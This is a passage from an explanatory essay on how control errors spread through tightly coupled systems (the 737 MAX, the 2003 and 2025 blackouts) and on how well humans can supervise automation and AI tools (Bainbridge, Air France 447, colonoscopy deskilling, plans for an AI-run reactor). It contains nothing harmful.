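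Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If teams that write for themselves catch 80% of the faults and teams that correct an AI draft catch 60%, then with 40 planted faults and one team of each kind the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.10

or 10 points. That is just enough to notice, and only if each fault is an independent test, which faults reviewed by the same few people are not. Ten teams of each kind would be much more convincing.

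The researchers could also test each team's understanding in the same trial by asking it a month later to explain, without consulting its documents, what happens if a pipe breaks while one emergency pump is under repair. If the teams that started from an AI draft answered as well as the others, Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection would be much weaker. If they answered worse, the department would have to count that as a drawback of the faster draft, even if every number in it was right.

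## How a control error spreads through a running system

If a wrong operating limit gets through drafting, review and licensing, it ends up in a running plant. How much harm it does there depends largely on how fast problems spread from one part of the plant to the next.

Suppose a pump sends 10 litres of cooling water per second to a chemical reactor. If the water passes through a raised tank holding 6,000 litres, the reactor still has water for ten minutes after the pump stops, which is probably long enough to start a spare. Without the tank, the reactor begins to heat up within seconds. The system without the tank is tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure affects others quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term well known in his theory of accidents. Designers often have good reasons for removing the slack, since a tank costs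 money and a tank of flammable liquid is itself a hazard.

As with Sleipner and the Mars orbiter, the best-documented cases involve conventional software and ordinary equipment.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

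Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. When a sensor on the side of the nose measured too high an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only if the g-force was also high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not update the safety assessment it had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known of the change.

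Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within a few seconds. Certification guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so one sensor was good enough. If the rating had been "catastrophic", the rules would have prohibited any design in which a single fault could cause the failure. The invented car in the section on hazard analysis lost safeguards in the same way.

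Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was consistent with industry guidelines. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transport committee (2020). The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it. In the real flights, that reading also set off airspeed and altitude warnings and a stall warning that shook the control column, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

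On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about nine seconds, and the captain used the trim switches to move it back. Five seconds after he let go, MCAS started again, because his corrections could not change the false reading. This happened more than twenty times. Limiting the size of each movement did not limit the total, so incomplete corrections could add up. If a pilot undoes only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser is 3 degrees further nose-down after six rounds. The captain mostly kept up, but he then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter.

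A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Indonesian report lists nine factors that contributed to the crash, including MCAS and a replacement sensor that a workshop had calibrated wrongly. The sensor fault would have been only a nuisance if the aircraft had compared its two sensors, as Boeing's revised software does. The revised software also acts only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

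### How one failure becomes many

An aircraft is one machine, and the damage stayed inside it. In a power grid, one failure can overload or disturb equipment hundreds of kilometres away. A simple way to think about this is a branching model, in which each failure triggers on average r others. One initial failure triggers r more, these trigger r² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

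provided r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2 failures, and if r is 0.9 it is 10. Near 1, a small loss of margin has a large effect. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 takes the total from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may stop only when little is left to fail.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Suppose r is 0.9 and the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events. About 41% of initial failures then trigger no others, while about 1 in 60 leads to a hundred failures or more. Operators could see dozens of harmless incidents and reasonably conclude that their grid was robust.

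Real grids differ from the model in several ways. When a line fails, its current moves to the remaining lines, so r rises during the event instead of staying constant. The next line to fail may be far away. A hot day can weaken many lines at once, so failures are not independent. Operators or automatic devices can also lower r if they act early enough.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began slowly enough that people could have stopped it. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

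| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | Missing data about a line outage spoils the regional coordinator's computer model of the grid |
| 14:14 | The alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stops without notice |
| 15:05 | A 345,000-volt line carrying 44% of its rated load touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same at 88% |
| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93%, and smaller lines nearby are failing too |
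| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects |
| 16:10 to 16:13 | Lines and power stations disconnect across the north-eastern United States and Ontario |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on audible and on-screen alarms to learn when a line failed. The alarm program stalled without warning, and for more than an hour the operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Psychologists found the same error of omission in the flight simulator. A backup server took over at 14:41, but the stalled program was transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server without checking with the control room that the alarms worked.

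The regional coordinator, which oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, might have noticed the problem. Its model was supposed to calculate every few minutes whether the grid could survive the loss of another line. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs while he corrected missing data, then gone to lunch without switching them back on. After he found the mistake, data on a second line turned out to be missing. The model was working properly again at 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis–Star line disconnected.

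The Sammis–Star line had no fault, but it was carrying far more than its normal load at a depressed voltage. To a protective relay, this closely resembles a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line as its settings required. Power then surged around Lake Erie by other routes, and relays elsewhere reacted in the same way. More than 500 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people lost 61,800 megawatts (MW) of supply.

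The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the cascade. That is 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. A constant r fits these failures poorly, because the first three large lines took 36 minutes to fail, while most of the generating units failed within a few minutes.

### Protection and the Iberian blackout of 2025

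A blackout on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The grid voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

The mechanism depends on reactive power. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries power that flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields. Too much of it in one area raises the voltage there. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, and many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it, in a fixed ratio to their output. For a plant with a typical power factor of 0.98, the ratio is

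reactive power = output × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2 × output

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars (MVAr) while voltages were rising. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, which also disconnected 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr. The loss of that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

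Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant to protect its insulation and electronics. This is right for that plant but bad for its neighbours, because the plant was holding the voltage down.

Albustami and Taha measured this effect in simulations of standard test grids. For each grid, they took the event with the largest predicted cascade and ran it with overvoltage relays on, with them off, and with a device that kept absorbing reactive power after a plant disconnected.

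| Simulated grid | Plants with relays | Plants that disconnected | Reached the trip condition, relays off | Disconnected, absorption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-node test grid | 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| North-eastern North America | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Great Britain | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

If the plants in the fourth column are the ones that the event affects directly, the branching formula gives a rough r of 0.73, 0.75 and 0.94 for the three grids. For the British grid, for example, 1 / (1 − 0.94) is about 17. Nearly all the plants in two of the grids had disconnected by the end, so the true r there was probably higher. Running a grid with the relays off could damage the plants that reach the trip condition. Keeping the absorption gave almost the same result, and so did letting the plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, which left 2, 0 and 1 disconnections.

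Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the disconnections in Spain did not comply with the applicable requirements. Some plants had protection thresholds below the legal limits, and some disconnected instantly although a short delay would have let the voltage spike pass. An earlier Spanish government report, summarised by Enlit World, found that some plants disconnected before the voltage passed the legal threshold and others after. The cause of the disconnection will probably never be known for a number of plants. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners had no fault recordings to hand over.

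Load shedding is the clearer example of protection that worked as designed but did not help. When generation falls short, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to restore the balance. It did so in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, says that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage in grids with weak voltage control. This is a general remark, not a finding about 28 April, and two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The Spanish government's report says only that load shedding may have contributed.

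The operators' corrections had also reduced the grid's safety margin. In the half hour before, power had twice oscillated between regions of the grid. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. It notes that the software for checking such actions typically runs only every five or ten minutes, so its results can be out of date after several quick actions.

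The official investigations attribute neither blackout to AI. The 2003 task force blamed poor understanding of the grid, operators who did not know its condition, uncut trees and weak support from the regional coordinators. ENTSO-E (2026) names oscillations, gaps in voltage control, different national practices, rapid output reductions and disconnecting generators. (The reports that EPRI reviewed do not describe the tools in the Spanish control room, so the most one can say is that AI played no known part.)

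### What trained controllers and forecasts add

A trained controller would have been fast enough to connect the Spanish reactors while people were still deciding, but so would a simple automatic switch. EPRI reports that the French grid operator has such switches on about half of its comparable equipment. Trained models are more useful where the right action depends on many measurements at once, as in a large distillation column or a crowded street. Some events happen too fast for any controller to respond. In Albustami and Taha's 39-node grid, cutting off one large customer load pushed a plant past its relay threshold within 5 milliseconds, while the fastest voltage control started to respond after 20 milliseconds.

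Like the surrogate models used in design, trained controllers are least reliable outside their training range, which is where grids most need reliable control. The National Academies write that existing methods have difficulty determining whether a new input lies outside that range. The range is hard even to define when the input is readings from hundreds of sensors, because no two moments are exactly alike. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the Iberian collapse as the first in continental Europe to involve a series of disconnections along with rising voltage. A controller trained only on the region's operating records would therefore have had no example to learn from. Engineers could add simulated cascades to the training data, but only of kinds they had thought of.

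The necessary measurement may be missing. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400,000-volt side was 417,900 volts, which is inside the normal European range. The relay was responding to a voltage that was too high on the other side. Albustami and Taha gave their screening method, which uses equations and no trained model, measurements from only the transmission side. It had too little data to judge 98% of the plants. The method could report that it lacked data, but a trained model might give an answer anyway.

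An overconfident forecast can be as harmful as a wrong command. Suppose that a grid's wind forecasts are typically off by 50 MW and the operator keeps 150 MW in reserve. Wind power then falls short of the forecast by more than the reserve about once in 700 forecasts. In unusual weather the typical error grows to 150 MW, but the forecasting tool still reports 50 MW. The operator therefore keeps the same reserve, and the shortfall exceeds it about once in six forecasts. If the tool had reported the larger error, the operator would have kept more in reserve.

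A controller's actions normally change the data it later reads. But when MCAS pushed the nose down, the faulty sensor kept reporting that it was too high, so MCAS pushed it down again. A trained controller with a stuck sensor could keep repeating the same correction too. Acting on a tool's predictions can also leave gaps in the data used to retrain it. If operators reduce solar output every time the tool predicts an overload, nobody finds out which overloads would really have happened, so retraining on those records can't correct the tool's false alarms.

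Even a good short-term decision can postpone a cascade instead of ending it. In the simulation of Great Britain, Albustami and Taha's method added 67 MVAr of absorption, which prevented all 17 disconnections within the one-second window it was designed for, but voltages kept rising and 12 plants disconnected afterwards. With a two-second window, the method added more absorption and no plant disconnected before the simulation ended. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect rewards, has the same weakness if the rewards stop too soon.

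Finally, many units may react alike. For example, 10,000 home batteries might each draw 5 kilowatts when charging. If each has an even chance of charging at a given moment, independently of the others, their total demand typically varies by about 250 kilowatts. If they all run the same model on the same price forecast, they may all start charging at once, raising demand by 50,000 kilowatts. This kind of shared reaction can happen without AI. Power Magazine reports that in Spain, data from two manufacturers showed rooftop solar units disconnecting as voltage rose.

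Driverless cars produced a mild example in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. Waymo said its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, treating them as four-way stops. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm before it proceeds. Each request was cautious, but so many cars asked at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

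A cautious action can also injure someone if the system has misjudged the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The car braked but still hit her. An investigation commissioned by Cruise and published in January 2024 found that the software had wrongly classed this as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. Such cars combine trained models with conventional code, so it isn't clear that a trained model made the error. The National Academies recommend that a system in a novel situation choose actions that add safety margin, such as slowing down. This works only if the system recognises that the situation is novel and the action is safe there. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a power station that disconnects may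 endanger the rest of the grid.

Tests in real plants and aircraft have gone better than one might expect from these cases. In early 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced operators had set by hand, and the plant later adopted it permanently. Yokogawa reported the result itself. Even if the controller never failed in those 840 hours, the test shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once every 280 hours, by the rule applied earlier to test questions.

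In tests by the US research agency DARPA, trained models flew a modified F-16 on 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time but did not have to during the dogfights. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor has a similar role. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, so an early version's safe flight hours are weak evidence that the last version was safe.

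## What human supervisors of automation can and cannot do

The safety pilots in DARPA's modified F-16 had to watch the trained model and take over if something went wrong. Many people in control rooms, cockpits and cars have the same job, and companies that want to use AI tools in operation usually promise that a person will keep doing it. Psychologists have studied how well people supervise machines since the Second World War. They mostly studied conventional automation, but their findings are more about people than about the machines, and people have not changed much since, so the findings should still be relevant to AI tools.

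### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge makes the classic case against relying on human supervisors of automation. She explains that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they can only automate what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

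To take over from the automatic system, operators need practised manual skills, a good knowledge of the plant and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. They acquire all of these by running the plant, which they now rarely do. A fault that the automatic system cannot handle is probably also unusual, so operators need more skill than before, even though they now have less.

Suppose operators make 1,000 adjustments a year by hand, and 10 of them are difficult. If automation takes over 950 of the easy ones, the operators make only 50, including the 10 difficult ones. They get a twentieth of the practice, and one in five of their adjustments is difficult instead of one in a hundred. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

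She was not against automation. One experiment she cites found that people controlled a single thing better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, so each part needs checking against other evidence.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Norman Mackworth ran the best-known experiment on watchkeeping for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. People watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that.

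Bainbridge infers from such studies that nobody can effectively watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" without an alarm. Mackworth's results are less extreme, since his watchers still caught about three-quarters of the jumps. But they had 24 jumps an hour to keep them alert, while a plant operator may wait years for a serious fault.

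An alarm makes up for lapses in a supervisor's attention only while it works. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm program stopped and the operators took more than an hour to realise it. Making people write down readings doesn't help much because, as Bainbridge points out, they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a chemical reactor at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling valve. As dirt slowly clogs the cooler, the controller opens the valve from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the display reads 80 °C throughout. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise and the operator has no cooling left to add. Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed weeks earlier that they had to keep opening it further. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to report such unusual movements and to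 make their own failures obvious.

A supervisor also has trouble judging whether the machine's decisions are right. If a computer uses more measurements than a person can and decides faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge proposes making the computer decide at a pace and by a method that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. This would seriously restrict machine-learned controllers, which are attractive mainly because they can handle hundreds of measurements at once.

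### How long it takes to take over

The most precise measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers at 70 miles per hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to. The car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of just under 3 seconds. A car that gives 10 seconds' warning therefore suits the average driver, but not everyone. (Eriksson and Stanton's drivers faced no emergency, and some of them may simply have been in no hurry.)

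Drivers who take over from automation can be holding the wheel before they have full control of the car. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that an operator who is out of practice will overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. She adds that such an operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

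Understanding the situation takes even longer. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), describes a handover of control from the automation to the pilots that came without warning.

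The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent airspeed readings and disconnected the autopilot.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other says they have lost the speeds |
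| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is right again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the speeds become invalid and the warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The sensors had therefore recovered after about a minute, but by then the aircraft had climbed too steeply. A climb uses up speed. If one ignores drag and engine thrust, an aircraft flying at speed v that climbs a height h is left with

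√(v² − 2gh)

where g is 9.81 m/s². Starting from 240 metres per second, a climb of 900 metres leaves about 200. The real aircraft lost more, partly because the engines were set below the thrust needed for level flight. It then stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to push the nose down, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up.

The crew received confusing information. Messages showed that the autopilot had disconnected and some protections were gone, but none identified the cause, a problem with the speed measurement. Guidance bars on the display vanished and reappeared, and may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the stall became very deep, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was so low. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, the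 readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall.

BEA found that the aircraft left its safe range of flight within a minute of the disconnection. Less than two minutes after the disconnection, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have saved it. The captain arrived about then. He had not seen how the trouble began, and the two co-pilots could not explain it to him.

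Lack of practice was part of the problem, as Bainbridge would have expected. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for ten minutes around each take-off and landing, he had less than 6 hours of manual flying, probably none of it at cruising height. All three pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. But they knew roughly what to expect in those sessions, and BEA considers that this left them unprepared for the surprise. The two co-pilots' stall training took place at low altitude, where an aircraft has much more margin before a stall.

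BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those aircraft crashed, so the accident does not prove that a crew in this position was bound to fail. But some of the earlier crews also treated the stall warning as false, so these pilots were not the only ones who did not react to it.

### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills decay is only partly right for pilots. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. But many had trouble with the mental tasks that go with hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A supervisor may therefore still be able to handle the controls but not know which actions to take.

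The most discussed recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after.

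Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so something else may have caused the drop. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more were men, which raises it. The result held after the researchers adjusted for both. Workload is a more serious objection. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from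 795 to 1,382, including those done with the tool. The second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot polyps may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They do not consider this harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. In a reply printed alongside the letter, the Polish team describes its work as generating a hypothesis and asks for proper trials.

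A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had a detection tool, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

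| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But their study is too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

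Even if the Polish result is entirely real, patients may still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the tool raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, detection improves overall as long as the tool is on for more than 43% of examinations. (The trials may exaggerate the gain, because some doctors in the comparison groups could already have been affected.) Such an average is less reassuring in a plant, where the automation may be on 99.9% of the time and the rest may consist mostly of emergencies.

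### Accidents that automation prevents

Automatic systems also rescue people. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot has not reacted by the last safe moment, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had passed out during a hard turn. By the early 2020s the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

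Training could not have replaced this system, because an unconscious pilot cannot supervise anything. The system's task is also easier than most, since climbing away from the ground with level wings is nearly always safe and the pilot gets back an aircraft in stable flight. The Air France crew, by contrast, had to take over because the computers no longer had reliable airspeed readings.

Designers can prepare people for sudden handovers from automation, and they can also make those handovers less frequent, as some newer aircraft do. The Boeing 787, for instance, can calculate a substitute airspeed from other measurements when its normal speed sensors fail.

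Flying has become far safer while cockpits have become more automated. Researchers at MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation probably accounts for much of that improvement, but engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved over the same period, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

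People and AI tools can also work well together when nobody has to take over in seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial is good evidence for supervised AI in calm conditions, but it provides little evidence about control rooms during an emergency.

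### Why accident records cannot settle the argument

Accident investigators study cases in which both the machine and the person failed. If either one prevents the accident, there is often no report. The table gives invented figures for two airlines, each with a million flights.

| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Automation fails, pilots recover | 99 | 9 |
| Automation fails, pilots do not recover | 1 | 1 |
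| Pilots make a dangerous mistake, automation corrects it | 19 | 199 |
| Pilots make a dangerous mistake, automation does not correct it | 1 | 1 |
| Accidents | 2 | 2 |

Two airlines could have identical accident records even if one depends heavily on its pilots and the other on its automation. Someone who read only those records could not tell which airline would suffer more from a cut in pilot training.

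When people prevent an accident, their success tends to become known by chance. The crew that landed the Lion Air 737 MAX safely despite a false sensor reading would have attracted little notice if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, workers at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, to restore cooling to their reactors. Their work is much less well known than the meltdowns at nearby Fukushima Daiichi. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a problem to eliminate, although procedures and automation would hardly work without it.

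Automatic rescues can be even less visible. If an aircraft's software limits a turn that the pilot has made too steep, the pilot may not notice or mention it. Flight recorders capture many of these events, so airlines could count them more systematically than they can count instances of good human judgement, but someone would still have to guess which events would otherwise have ended in a crash.

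### Plans for AI in reactor operation

The AI tools now common at American nuclear plants only handle documents, but reactors already rely on conventional automation, which can shut them down within seconds. Bainbridge likewise thought that very fast failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

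The trade magazine POWER (2026) reported in February that Idaho National Laboratory was working with the chip maker NVIDIA on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. This is a research project, not evidence that such a reactor works. 404 Media reported plans for under 5% human intervention in normal operation, but that figure is only an official's estimate. According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf told 404 Media that the slides showed an "even more ambitious (and dangerous) use of AI" than the department had previously advertised.

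The 5% figure is hard to judge without knowing whether it refers to hours, actions or decisions. In the hypothetical plant with 1,000 adjustments a year, operators still made 5% of them, including all the difficult ones. A figure for normal operation also leaves out the abnormal situations in which people matter most. If the staff of an AI-run reactor rarely touch the controls, they will need much more simulator time than today's operators, and a budget based on fewer staff may not cover it.

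An AI-run reactor could be reasonably safe if it is small enough to cool itself without pumps, because its supervisors would have hours or days to decide what to do. A large reactor leaves them less room for error. Its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of full power and some hours later about 1%. For a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, that is about 180 megawatts falling to 30, and this heat has to be removed. The Fukushima Daiichi reactors that were running when the earthquake struck shut down automatically, as designed, but melted down after the tsunami cut off their cooling.

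### What a supervisor needs

Engineers can calculate whether a supervisor has enough time to act. The time to notice a problem, understand it, act, and wait for the plant to respond must be shorter than the time until harm occurs. Suppose the piston pump described earlier has an alarm at 11 bar. If the pressure rises by half a bar per second, it reaches 16 bar 10 seconds after the alarm. If the pump stops in 3 seconds, as the designer believed from the data sheet, the operator has 7 seconds to react. But the real pump takes 10 seconds to stop, so the operator has none, and the data sheet error has disabled the human safeguard as well as the automatic one. To avoid such situations, nuclear regulators in several countries expect new plants to cope without operator action for about the first 30 minutes of an accident.

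Supervisors also need some information that doesn't pass through the system they supervise. Bainbridge favoured showing the most important readings on directly wired instruments and leaving only the details to software. An AI controller should show what it is compensating for and flag unreliable inputs, although a trained model may not detect them.

Supervisors who have formal authority to intervene must also be able to use it in practice. On Air France 447, the less experienced co-pilot was flying while the more experienced one gradually took the lead, and at one point each took control from the other without announcing it. Supervisors may also hesitate for fear of blame. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that a doctor might find it safer to agree with an AI tool than to defend having overruled it. An operator who shuts down a plant because of a false alarm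 can cost the company a lot of money, so the company has to make clear in advance that it will accept some unnecessary shutdowns.

Practice is the most demanding requirement. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or using good simulators where that is too risky. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI tool switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. But if the tool really adds 8 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, practising without it on 100 real patients would leave about 8 with an adenoma that the doctor would otherwise have found. Simulators avoid this harm, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants training to cover general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses.

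Finally, a supervisor who doesn't understand what is happening needs a safe action to fall back on. The pump's operator can stop the pump. A pilot has no equivalent, but when the speed readings fail, holding a known nose angle and engine setting comes fairly close.

If any of these conditions is missing, engineers should not count on the supervisor when they calculate risk. Suppose engineers assume in a safety case that the pump's operator will prevent nine out of ten dangerous pressure rises. If the operator has no time to act, the true risk is ten times their estimate.

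## Whether accidents in complex systems can be prevented

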